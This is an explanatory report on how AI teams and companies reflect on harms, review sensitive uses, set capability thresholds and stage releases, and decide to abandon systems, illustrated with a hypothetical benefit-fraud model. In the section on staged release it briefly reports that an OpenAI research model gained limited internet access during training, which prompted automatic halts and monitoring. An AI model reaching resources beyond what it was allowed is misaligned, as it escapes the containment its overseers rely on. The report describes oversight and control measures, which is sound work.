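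Nobody systematically recorded whether the teams carried out their objectives, so the evidence covers the teams' plans much better than their products. In 2023, Lange and colleagues said they were studying the method's effectiveness in other work, but three years later they still had no formal evaluation. They also ran the workshops they were assessing.

### One session on the fraud model

Suppose the city's team holds a workshop before it chooses any data, with four engineers, a product manager, a caseworker and the deputy head of the benefits office. The workshop uses a story set five years in the future, in which the city announces that it has recovered a record sum from fraudsters. The same week, a school reports that two pupils are coming in hungry. Their mother qualifies for benefits but never applied, because she had heard that the computer flags people without documents.

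In a role-play, an engineer plays the mother. When the caseworker asks why she didn't apply, he realises that the model could never have found her, because the city's records start only when someone applies. The team then asks whether unpaid entitlements matter more than fraud.

Nobody in the room knows how much money goes unclaimed, so the team makes assumptions. If each of the 2,000 fraudulent claims costs $3,000 a year, fraud costs the city $6 million, and the model could find at most $4.8 million of it. If 10,000 eligible households each miss out on $3,000, they lose $30 million.

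The deputy head objects that the unclaimed money is still in the city's budget, whereas stolen money is gone. She adds that fraud is deliberate and that residents who read about it may stop supporting benefits for anyone. The caseworker replies that the benefit exists so that poor families can pay their rent. On that view, paying too little is as much a failure as paying too much, and $3,000 matters more to a family than to a city.

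The team can't settle this disagreement from the totals, but it can compare what each project would do. Suppose a model for finding unpaid entitlements had the same accuracy as the fraud model, with 1,600 correct flags and 4,900 wrong ones. A wrong flag would lead to an unnecessary letter, while a wrong flag from the fraud model in the second city leads to a suspended payment. If half of the 1,600 correctly flagged households claimed, they would receive $2.4 million a year that they are owed. This would cost the city the same amount, which helps explain why nobody had asked for this model.

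The new project also has problems. To find people who never applied, the city would need other records, such as lists of children who get free school meals, and reusing personal information without consent conflicts with the ACM and AAAI codes. By the end of the day, the team decides to estimate the unclaimed amount before training anything, and to ask the city to consider a model that finds missed entitlements. The deputy head agrees to the estimate but points out that her budget is for fraud.

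### Observers in the laboratory

A team may forget a workshop within weeks. Erik Fisher's socio-technical integration research instead places a social scientist or humanities scholar in a laboratory for weeks or months. The visitor regularly asks researchers about decisions they are making: what has come up, what they are considering, what else they could do, and what might follow. On the fraud project, the visitor might ask about missing documents on the day the engineer decides whether to include them.

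Lange and colleagues cite studies that recorded "modulations", changes in what researchers considered or did because of these conversations. One study found such changes even on a shortened schedule. These studies offer better evidence of effects on the work itself than the workshops do. But the visitor often both prompts a change and decides whether to count it. Much of this research also took place outside AI, in fields such as nanotechnology and biotechnology.

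An observer can also keep a record. Wu (2024), in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, studied a Swiss-Maltese foundation's AI laboratory from October to December 2023, while it worked on a system that summarises conferences. Wu attended meetings, examined code and interviewed staff, but did not test whether an observer's presence changed the staff's decisions. Official documents tend to leave out the options a team rejected, so Wu proposes "ethnographic audit trails", accounts that an observer writes during development. In the benefit-fraud case, such an account might show who decided that a late wage report counted as fraud, and which alternatives they had considered.

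Engineers may leave ethics to specialists. In *The Shape of AI Ethics in Practice*, Jensen and Murthy studied six interdisciplinary AI teams through 30 interviews and the teams' proposals and reports. One interviewee said that engineers just try to solve problems, while "the social science team takes care of people". Jensen and Murthy recommend organising projects so that each discipline needs the other's work to do its own.

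### Software that suggests harms

Few teams can have a philosopher on staff, but software can prompt developers to think about harms. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for people who make AI applications by writing instructions to a language model. The tool compares the instructions with a database of past AI incidents and shows news reports about similar ones. A language model then suggests possible uses, the people affected and the harms they might suffer. The developer can edit these suggestions or add to them.

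The researchers tested Farsight on 42 people at Google. Each participant listed possible harms from an email summariser, practised on a second application with one of three aids, and then listed harms from an article summariser without help. One group of 14 practised with Farsight, another with a shorter version, and the third with a written guide that combined existing resources.

Both Farsight groups listed significantly more harms afterwards than before, but the average likelihood and severity of those harms stayed the same. The likelihood and severity ratings are weak evidence because the seven raters agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance, with agreement scores of 0.14 on likelihood and 0.09 on severity.

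The experiment measured awareness within a single session, using applications that the researchers had supplied, so it couldn't show whether anyone would change a real product. Farsight doesn't help developers reduce the harms they find, and it is designed for a person who writes the instructions themselves. If a coding agent writes them, the developer may not see the warning.

*RiskLens* (2026) describes two other tools. BLIP collects undesirable consequences of technology from online articles, and ExploreGen suggests possible uses of a system and sorts them by the EU AI Act's risk categories. *RiskLens* itself ranks past incidents by how closely they match a product's technical features, operation and users. *AI LEGO* (2025) helps colleagues who don't develop AI themselves find problematic design choices early.

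People who volunteer to test such tools may already care about ethics. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore focused on practitioners with no particular interest in "responsible AI", the industry's term for work on such harms. The study used language models to write "sticky stories", short accounts of severe and unexpected harms from a practitioner's own kind of product. In one, maintenance software keeps delaying repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift traps the disabled employee who depends on it.

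In a study of 29 practitioners, mostly from this less interested group, those who read sticky stories spent ten times more time identifying harms than those who read ordinary ones. They also found five times as many new categories of harm. But stories chosen for surprise may draw attention away from common harms. For example, the fraud model is more likely to delay a family's rent money by three weeks than to cause a scandal, but the delay makes a less surprising story.

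### Values and harms in early design

Two studies from 2026 examined designers while they were still deciding what an AI product should be. For *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition*, Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026) created a toolkit with 24 cards about values and harms, a library of AI capabilities, and a map on which designers place two conflicting values. Thirty designers watched videos of an early version and rated its usefulness at 6.47 out of 7 but their likelihood of adopting it at 5.57. Twenty-six of them hesitated because they would have to leave their usual design software. The researchers then moved the toolkit into that software and removed a feature for scoring values, which many designers had found arbitrary.

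Twelve designers then used the new version for about 45 minutes each and revised the central ideas of their products as they worked. One had planned a study aid that would suggest breaks when it detected stress. After placing the autonomy card next to another, he saw that he was taking a choice away from students and restructured the whole idea.

Designers who came across the harm cards in the first ten minutes made an average of 3.26 substantial revisions, compared with 1.84 for those who reached them later. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues take this as evidence that early attention to harm matters. It may be, but the first group also had more time left to revise, and designers weren't randomly assigned to the groups. The study also didn't include designers who worked without the toolkit. It does show that designers changed their plans, which Farsight's study didn't measure, though no company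 was planning to build these products.

The other study suggests a reason to be cautious about asking AI to help people reflect. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues gave 18 designers 20 minutes to devise an AI product with the help of a chatbot or similar tool, and asked each to centre it on one of ten values. Efficiency was the most popular choice. They found that 13 of the 18 deferred too readily to the AI's suggestions, which sounded technically expert and seemed to fit the chosen value. One designer realised afterwards that she had been "letting one AI define the possibilities for another AI". The designer who chose sustainability sketched a system that would probably need continuous data collection and retraining, but did not mention the energy this would use.

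A fraud team that asked a chatbot for possible harms might similarly get a plausible list about bias and privacy and stop looking for others. The team could reduce this risk by writing its own list first.

### Who is in the room

People can only question assumptions that someone present can notice. The mother in the fraud team's story is invented, and the engineer who plays her can only imagine her experience. People who attend may also not speak up. In one Google workshop, a senior manager defended decisions he had already made while junior staff stayed quiet. The facilitators collected written answers before the next discussion and invited junior engineers to speak by name. By the afternoon, they were challenging him.

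Such techniques help only the people who take part, and Lange and colleagues accept that the teams most resistant to ethical reflection may never volunteer. The best reply to the criticism is that reflection shouldn't replace methods like value-sensitive design, which elicit values from stakeholders, but can show a team whom it has forgotten to ask. Without the workshop, the fraud team would have interviewed only claimants. It now knows that it also needs to find people who never claimed.

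### When reflection becomes a ritual

When companies require reflection, employees may treat it as paperwork. Before designing their stories, Nahar and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings at an organisation that had written detailed templates for responsible AI. One data scientist skipped the sections on fairness. Another team filled in its templates after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied.

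Google's workshops avoid some of this by being voluntary, but they then miss the people who would have treated them as a formality. They can also become rituals in a subtler way. Facilitators win engineers' trust partly by presenting ethics as helpful to the product, and Lange and colleagues warn that ethics may then lose its capacity to challenge the product's direction. Facilitators do invite teams to ask whether some aims are worth pursuing at all, but none of the five episodes the paper describes in detail ends with a team dropping its project.

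One remedy is to ask each team, some months later, which decision the session changed. A team whose plans were already sound may honestly answer "none", but if every team in a company gives that answer, the sessions are a formality.

### Changed views without power

The fraud team now doubts that fraud is the right problem, but the deputy head controls the budget. Lange and colleagues concede that no workshop can resolve conflicts between commercial pressure and social values. They argue that earning a team's trust is necessary but not sufficient for responsible innovation. Time can also be short. One of Jensen and Murthy's interviewees said that interdisciplinary projects took longer and brought no reward.

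*Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* offers a partial reply. At companies like Google, teams often define a problem and choose a solution before they make recommendations to executives, so a team that changes its mind at that stage can change what the executives see. This is less true of a supplier whose customer has already ordered a fraud model. Even there, the deputy head couldn't have considered a model for unpaid entitlements until somebody thought of it.

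*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) suggests that teams list benefits and harms as fully as they can and consider whether the project is worth continuing, but it gives no explicit guidance on which harms should force a redesign. A team could agree on those harms before it starts. For example, the fraud team and the deputy head might decide that she will take the alternative to the head of the benefits office if unclaimed benefits exceed fraud by more than three to one.

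The team could also invite the head to the workshop, since she has the authority to change the project. But engineers may be less willing to question the project in front of the person who commissioned it. They might do better to meet without her first, then show her the estimate and the case for the other model while the city can still choose between them.

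## How do companies decide which uses and releases to allow?

A company that builds AI systems can, for example, refuse to sell a fraud-detection model to a benefits office, attach conditions to the sale, or hold the model back until it is safer. Companies make these decisions using published principles, internal reviews of risky products, and conditions for releasing a model.

### Google's principles, 2018 to 2025

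Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after staff protested its work for the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, listed applications the company would not pursue. According to DatacenterDynamics, these included technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms.

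Google's pledge was narrower than SiliconANGLE's (2025) summary of it, which described a promise not to design or deploy tools that "could be used" for weapons or surveillance. Under the actual wording, Google could arguably have sold image-recognition software with mostly civilian uses to an army, because injuring people was not the software's principal purpose.

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. SiliconANGLE reports that the company now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

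Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, defended the new principles in a blog post that Fortune (2025) quotes. They described a "global competition" for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development." They also wrote that companies and governments that share values such as freedom and respect for human rights should work together.

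This gives Google a reason to work with democratic armies. It doesn't explain why the company dropped its limit on surveillance, which had ruled out only surveillance that broke international norms. Google could reply that its new commitment to international law and human rights covers the same ground, but outsiders would find that commitment harder to check. Anyone who discovered a Google weapon would have known the company had broken its 2018 pledge, whereas two people with the same facts can disagree about whether oversight was "appropriate". In a letter to Google, US Senator Markey's office made a similar complaint about vague language.

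Former employee Alex Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Google later signed an AI deal with the Pentagon, and that Hassabis insisted the company's principles "haven't changed". That could be true if Hassabis meant the 2025 text, which no longer lists forbidden applications that a military contract could breach.

Neither version would settle the benefit-fraud case. The model isn't a weapon, and checking a claim against the city's own records isn't obviously the kind of surveillance Google had ruled out. The 2018 promise to avoid "overall harm" is too vague to settle it.

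### How Microsoft reviews a sensitive use

Somebody has to judge the cases that principles leave open. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes how the company has done this:

1. An employee, who may be a salesperson, considers whether a proposed use might deny someone an important service such as housing or insurance, create a significant risk of physical or psychological harm, or restrict human rights. If it might, she reports it.
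2. A "Responsible AI Champ", a colleague with training in the company's policies, gathers the facts with the project team and Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. They assess the effects on individuals and society, and look for guidance from similar past cases.
3. If they find none, or need more expertise, the champ takes the case to a working group of specialists.
4. The group recommends ways to reduce the risk. It can pass difficult cases to a company-wide committee, and senior executives decide those that are both new and high-impact.
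5. The champ and the Office of Responsible AI advise the project team to add technical safeguards, train people or narrow the project. Sometimes they advise it not to proceed.

In one case, a law enforcement agency wanted face recognition for three purposes: checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons, and confirming who prisoners were as they moved around. The working group decided on each separately. It refused to support the use at traffic stops because it thought nobody could yet prevent the system's mistakes from causing serious harm. A wrong match can lead to a wrongful arrest, and studies had found that such systems misidentify women and minorities more often.

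The group allowed a trial in the prisons, provided that people kept control of the system and that the agency trained its staff and came back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else. The agency dropped its plan to use the system at traffic stops.

Microsoft has since reorganised the process. According to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), a specialist team now sets requirements for each case, with help from company experts in fields such as human rights and privacy.

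### The fraud model under review

Suppose the fraud model's supplier uses Microsoft's process. The second city's plan clearly belongs in the first category, because stopping payments denies people money for rent. The first city's plan is less clear, because the older criteria cover uses that "might directly result" in the denial of a service, and a flag there only prompts a caseworker to reread the file. A salesperson who wants to close the deal could honestly decide that she has nothing to report.

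Microsoft's newer criteria leave less room for this because they cover any "foreseeable use or misuse" that could significantly affect someone's life opportunities. The first city could begin stopping payments next year, so the salesperson should report both sales.

If the reviewers followed the police decision, they would probably refuse to support automatic suspensions. They might allow a trial in the first city if it trained its caseworkers and consulted the reviewers again before changing what a flag triggers. They could also adopt a safeguard used in Smart Impression, a Microsoft feature that drafts summaries of radiologists' findings. After a sensitive-use review, the product team left the feature off by default and required radiologists to approve each draft before it entered a patient's record. The fraud software could likewise keep paying every claimant until a caseworker signed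 a decision to stop.

Relying on past cases could also cause mistakes. Once the supplier has approved the first city's system, a champ may see "benefit-fraud detection" on the second city's form and apply the same guidance. But the two cities could use identical models and treat flagged claimants differently, so the form would have to include what happens to claimants after the model flags them.

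### How often does review change a product?

According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), its employees have submitted more than 1,900 cases for sensitive-use review since 2019, including over 450 in the year to June 2026. Nearly 30% of that year's cases involved systems built for particular customers, as the fraud model would be.

These figures show how busy the reviewers are but not how many cases they refuse, so a company that refused 100 of the 450 cases could publish the same total as one that refused none.

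Biometric Update reports that Microsoft says it has declined some applications, including a California police request for real-time face recognition. Review also led to a change in Copilot Voice, which lets people talk to Microsoft's chatbot. The product team added a mechanism that blocks the chatbot's speech if it differs too much from the voices on offer, so that it can't imitate a real person. But Microsoft chose which cases to describe, and companies rarely publicize approvals they regret.

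A company could publish how many cases it approved as proposed, changed or refused each year. If customers might worry about being identified, it could give totals for broad fields such as healthcare, which would reveal little about any one customer.

### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Companies can review a use only if they know what it will be, and a general-purpose model has too many uses to review one by one. Developers of the most capable models therefore also assess what harm a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted against the developers' wishes. They identify dangerous abilities in advance, define the level at which each would require stronger safeguards, and test each new model for them.

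OpenAI decides which uses and releases to allow under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Because Astra reached this level, OpenAI had to add stronger safeguards.

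Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for executives to decide later that a promising product's risks are acceptable. But the company usually sets the threshold and runs the tests itself, and it can change the rules, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. Tests are also better at revealing an ability than at ruling one out, because a model that fails may succeed with better instructions or tools.

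Companies also have to decide what to do if their safeguards aren't good enough. In a statement in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it identifies a risk it can't "sufficiently mitigate", though Microsoft itself decides what counts as sufficient.

Some thresholds now come from the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that meet definitions in a California statute and the EU AI Act. Unlike the company's own framework, it depends on their thresholds for computing power. Regulators can check computing power fairly easily, but it is a crude guide to harm. The fraud model would put 4,900 honest households at risk, even though an ordinary office computer could probably train it.

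### Written safety arguments

When a model crosses a threshold, somebody has to show that the safeguards work. Companies in industries such as aviation and nuclear power do this with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft, because models become complex in new ways as they grow more capable.

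A safety case for the first city's fraud model might begin with the claim that no household will lose its benefits because of an unchecked flag. This claim depends on two others, that the software can't stop a payment until a caseworker enters a reason and that caseworkers judge the files properly. Engineers could test the software in an afternoon, but they would need evidence from the benefits office for the claim about caseworkers.

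About 75% of the flags are wrong, so careful caseworkers should dismiss around 4,900 of the 6,500. If they uphold 60% of the flags, or 3,900, at least 2,300 of those flags must be against honest households, because only 1,600 of the flagged claims are fraudulent. The safety case would then fail even though the software had worked perfectly. By writing out the argument, the team would also learn before launch that it needed to count dismissals.

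The people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, so they may find weak evidence persuasive. A reviewer whose job is to look for flaws can help, especially if she doesn't report to the same manager.

### From research to staff use to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and public release. The company requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The fraud team could divide its project in the same way.

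| Stage | OpenAI's main protection | Equivalent for the fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Keep the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment | Test it on old claims, with no link to the payment system |
| Staff use | Test whether the model behaves as intended, and monitor it closely | Let caseworkers in one district see the flags, and count how many they dismiss |
| Release | Guard against misuse and misbehaviour on a large scale | Sell it to other cities, with conditions on what a flag can trigger |

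OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, training stops automatically. Staff can also order a halt, and a central system then cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds. The company adopted these rules after a research model gained limited internet access in September.

A company has reason to review a model even before its own staff use it. Employees give AI agents access to the company's code and computers, so a model that misbehaves can do serious damage before its release.

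A review is only useful if somebody can block a release. The nonprofit that oversees OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee that can do this. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, cites testimony in a lawsuit from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. Such testimony is better evidence than a company's description of its own procedures. How much the delays achieved depends on what OpenAI changed during them.

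### Removing an ability from the model

Since a company can't recall a model that people have downloaded, any lasting limit has to be part of the model itself.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

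Filtering doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%. The filtered model still scored 81%, which was 48 points above its predecessor's 33%. Without filtering, the gain would have been 57.5 points, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. One likely reason the loss wasn't larger is that a model with strong general programming skills can work out many attacks on its own.

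Moonshot's filtering probably deters casual misuse more than it hinders a well-funded attacker, because someone with enough skill and computing power could train the missing material back into a downloaded copy. Filtering also makes the model less useful to security staff, who look for the same flaws as attackers in order to fix them.

The fraud model's supplier could limit its product in a similar way by leaving out any function that stops payments. The second city then couldn't suspend payments to households just by changing a setting. It would have to write the function itself, which would take engineers and time, and an official would have to approve the work.

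### Limits on what customers do

A company that keeps control of a model can write limits into its contracts, though a powerful customer may refuse them. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The government declared the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts defence contractors' use of its products, and Anthropic sued.

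Supporters of the Pentagon's position argue that elected governments should decide how armies fight, because voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. They add that an army can't depend on a supplier that might object mid-operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. And some surveillance may be lawful only because the legislators who let agencies buy commercial records didn't foresee software that could combine them into a profile of every citizen.

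The same disagreement could arise over the fraud model. If local law lets a city suspend benefits during an investigation, a contract that allows "any lawful purpose" would permit the second city's plan. A supplier that objects would have to explicitly prohibit automatic suspension in the contract.

If a company refuses a contract term, the government can still pursue its policy by looking for another supplier, and Google's deal suggests that it can find one.

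A supplier that can't see how a customer uses its product will find it hard to enforce even a limit the customer accepts. The war on Iran began in late February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the military's Maven system, made by the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

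In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision about a strike, but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). Any use of Claude in that strike wouldn't necessarily have broken Anthropic's terms, because a ban on fully autonomous weapons still allows software to suggest targets to an officer who approves them.

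How much time that officer has matters. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, although many people would have shared the work. The benefits office could have the same problem. Its contract might require a caseworker to read every flagged file, but the supplier won't know whether she spends half an hour or half a minute on each unless the contract also entitles it to that information.

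### What ethics staff can change

Principles and reviews depend on the employees who apply them. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. The interviewees could measure problems much more easily than they could get them fixed, because fixing bias may delay a launch or remove a feature that managers want to sell.

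Well-defined release procedures gave ethics staff more influence, but product managers usually made the final decision. At a company with such procedures and well-defined ethics guidelines, one interviewee joined a major project and was told, "You have 3 months before we ship", and that the findings would make no difference.

Ethics staff had the most success when they could point to a legal requirement, a better product or a public scandal. One said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any amount of disagreement from executives. Another said that when there was no legal risk and fairness work would seriously hurt the product, there was "virtually no way" to get it done.

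Suppose an employee of the fraud model's supplier raises the problem of people who have fled violent homes without their documents. She may not find a law that clearly covers them. They are a small group, and the supplier's customer is the city, which may be happy with the model. Arguing that ethics makes a better product therefore works badly for indirect stakeholders, who can't take their business elsewhere. A scandal might persuade the managers, but only after families had lost their rent money.

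Several interviewees thought product managers should decide, and saw their own job as providing information. This division of work is reasonable, since managers also have to consider a product's benefits and cost. But a company that organises work this way can't present its ethics team as an independent check.

Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed only ethics staff, recruited through LinkedIn, personal contacts and recommendations. Product managers might have described the same disputes differently. The interviews also took place in 2023, before the EU passed its AI Act. If legal requirements are the most effective argument, newer laws should have strengthened ethics staff's position. Microsoft says it analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws when it revised its internal standard. But staff may still treat an internal standard as paperwork, as Nahar and colleagues found.

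### Ethics washing

Critics accuse companies of ethics washing, or using ethical principles to look good or to persuade legislators that regulation is unnecessary. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Ahlawat and colleagues describe "decoupling", in which an organisation adopts the policies outsiders expect but doesn't change its everyday decisions. In a large company, even the staff may believe the policies are working.

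Ahlawat and colleagues also draw on research by Waldman, who found that vague privacy laws let companies define what compliance means. Judges can then come to accept a company's policies and procedures as proof of compliance, whether or not they work. If courts treat AI the same way, a review process could protect the fraud model's supplier from lawsuits without protecting claimants.

Defenders reply that a public commitment gives staff and outsiders something to enforce. Because Google had published a list in 2018, journalists could report exactly what it removed in 2025, a senator could object, and Turner could accuse the company of failing to keep its promises.

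But none of these people could make Google restore the list. Google changed its policy although publishing the list had made doing so more embarrassing.

One way to test the charge against a particular company is to look for decisions that went against its commercial interests. Microsoft turned down part of a police contract, and Anthropic refused terms that a very large customer wanted. These cases show that principles sometimes affect decisions, though a company could still refuse one publicized contract and approve many harmful ones without publicity.

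A commitment is stronger when somebody outside the company can enforce it. If the fraud model's supplier only announces that it opposes automatic suspensions, it can quietly drop the policy when sales are poor. It could instead put the rule in its contract with the city, publish the contract, and give a claimants' organisation the right to inspect the records. A family whose payments stopped without a caseworker's decision could then ask that organisation to hold the city to the contract.

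## When do developers decide not to build, or to stop?

Instead of building a fraud model and refusing to let a city use it to suspend payments automatically, a supplier could decide not to build the model at all. Non-development means deciding not to build a proposed system, and abandonment means deciding to stop building or using a system after work on it has begun. Either can be a mistake, because some of these systems would have done more good than harm.

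### Why projects stop

Chappidi and Singh collected reasons for stopping from about 160 academic papers, news reports and other documents, and sorted them into six groups. They then looked for those reasons in real decisions, starting with the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving algorithms. They found 91 entries, out of 2,109, in which an organisation had abandoned an AI system. They also surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five they thought their organisations should have abandoned but had not.

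| Reasons | Examples | Database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | Discrimination, loss of privacy | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | Objections from users, experts or staff | 45 or 48 | 8 |
| Law | Data protection rules, fear of lawsuits | 37 or 38 | 1 |
| Development problems | Too little data, a target nobody can measure | 23 or 26 | 14 |
| Organisational dynamics | New priorities, no senior sponsor | 3 or 10 | 9 |
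| Resources | Too little money, computing power or expertise | 4 | 9 |

Many cases had several reasons. Where the table has two figures, Chappidi and Singh give one in their text and the other in their summary table.

Ethical concerns contributed to 89% of the database cases but only 18% of the survey cases, mainly because the two sources capture different projects. Journalists and campaigners report on systems that have hurt or alarmed people. They usually learn of a system only once it is in use, and organisations dropped 85% of the database systems after deployment. Outsiders also rarely see a project's budget or office politics, so public reports will omit these reasons for dropping a project.

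Many of the survey respondents' projects ran into trouble before release, when the respondents could see them but no outsider could have objected. Several respondents also described modest internal tools, such as one that summarised notifications for software engineers, which raise fewer ethical questions than face recognition does.

Neither source shows how often AI projects end for ethical reasons. The database covers projects that became controversial, and the survey is very small and recruited participants through professional networks. The survey does suggest that many projects end for practical reasons without entering the public record.

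Most respondents reported no particular process for deciding whether to build, which may help explain why some teams acted late on basic flaws. One team that wanted to identify fraudulent cryptocurrency users had trouble labelling its data and had no reliable record of who the fraudsters were, but it stopped only when it was retraining its model. The benefit-fraud team also lacks a reliable record of who committed fraud. Another respondent had warned that a tool for reading leases would invent details, but the client wanted an AI product.

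Chappidi and Singh suggest arguing against systems on the basis of cost, even when the systems have ethical problems. The head of a benefits office might give more weight to the cost of two extra caseworkers than to an argument about fairness. But an objection based on cost no longer holds if the system becomes cheaper.

### How campaigns end a system

For cases in which outsiders demand an end to a system, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, examined 40 campaigns. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems in at least one place. The campaigns tended to go through six stages, though these could overlap or repeat:

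1. Discovery: people learn that a system exists, or that it does harm. Pittsburgh experimented with a predictive policing algorithm for over a year before the public found out.
2. Diagnosis: critics gather evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home-care nurses to estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect 1,200 patients.
3. Dissemination: critics publicise what they have found, through the press, social media or protests.
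4. Dialogue: the owner responds. When a woman described harmful advice from a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, an official accused her of lying, then retracted the accusation.
5. Decision: the owner repairs the system, leaves it alone or abandons it, or a court or legislature forces the owner to stop.
6. Death: the owner withdraws the system, and the people it harmed seek redress.

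Most owners who abandoned a system did so by choice, often after publicity. Oregon halted a four-year pilot of a tool for screening child-welfare reports two weeks after an Associated Press story. Lawsuits took much longer. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement over an algorithm that had cut their clients' care budgets.

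Consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that organisations used to judge people, who often didn't know an algorithm was involved. Claimants, like others judged by such systems, are in a weaker position than consumers. Systems that other work depended on were also harder to remove, so Johnson and colleagues advise owners to budget for a backup from the start.

Switching a system off seldom repaired the damage, because most owners left its past decisions in place. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care an algorithm had cut, but hundreds of others in the same position got nothing. The supplier paid none of the settlement. If the second city dropped its model, the 4,900 honest households would likewise get no remedy unless somebody reopened their cases.

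The researchers chose well-documented cases, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate for campaigns. Few owners explained their decisions publicly, and some may have had undisclosed financial reasons. Johnson and colleagues also found some of their cases in the AIAAIC Repository, so their study isn't fully independent evidence that ethical objections get systems shut down.

### How public agencies decide

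One person can stop an agency from releasing an AI tool. For *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (2024), Kawakami, Coston and colleagues interviewed 16 people at three US public agencies. At one agency, a director blocked the release of a tool that staff had developed to score reports of child maltreatment for risk. She belonged to a minority, had been a teenage parent, and had dealt with child services, and she thought the tool wouldn't have helped her. A manager of AI developers disagreed, telling the researchers that it would probably have rated her case as extremely low risk and so benefited her.

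Frontline workers who had tried new AI tools objected that the tools depended on consistent data entry, which fell to them. Leaders who favoured AI tended to think that frontline workers objected because they misunderstood it. Workers also wanted to help choose what a model should predict, but developers generally brought them in later, to try out a tool that already existed. One member of an agency's research staff had told colleagues, "This seems to be all about us", out of worry that agencies chose tools to meet their own targets.

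An agency that buys a system may know even less about it. Officials in one city noticed that a tool for assessing roads was directing investment towards some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods. When they asked why, the supplier said the information was proprietary. Agencies found it hard to write the right demands into a contract before they had seen the tool. A city buying a fraud model could at least insist on a contract that requires the supplier to explain which facts raise a claimant's score, and lets the city cancel if it won't.

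The researchers found 19 suitable agencies, but only three took part, and just four of the 16 participants worked on or near the front line. Agencies that agree to take part in research may be more willing than others to discuss their doubts.

### Why abandoned systems return

Johnson and colleagues use the term "reincarnation" for what happened to PredPol, a company that sold software to predict where crimes would happen. After the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, PredPol renamed itself Geolitica. SoundThinking, another police supplier, acquired some of its intellectual property in 2023 and was still maintaining versions of the software when they wrote.

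A system can survive being dropped, partly because a customer can cancel only its own contract. Palo Alto dropped PredPol while dozens of other American cities kept it. Laws often let development continue too. Every relevant policy that Johnson and colleagues found banned the use of a system but not its development. A supplier can also remove the feature that caused complaints and keep selling the rest, as HireVue did when it took facial analysis out of its software for screening job applicants.

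Developers also revive systems when the reason for stopping was temporary. Respondents to Chappidi and Singh's survey said they might resume projects if they had more time or staff, and some organisations had found it cheaper or easier to buy a similar tool. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write down what would have to change before anyone revives a project. This can prevent a careless revival and also lets a good project that lacked money restart.

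### Tests of whether to build at all

Much guidance on responsible AI assumes that someone has already decided to build, and value-sensitive design can have the same weakness. Some public bodies now start before that decision. San Francisco's *SF AI Playbook* tells staff to confirm that a problem needs AI, then choose the simplest approach that works.

Srinivasan and Laird (2025), in *To AI or Not to AI*, set out a fuller test for public agencies. An agency first identifies a pressing problem and sets a measurable goal. It then lists possible solutions, including some without technology, and compares them. For the AI option, it considers the evidence that AI works for this purpose, the quality of the data, its own ability to run the system, and the risks. If it chooses AI, it publishes its reasoning.

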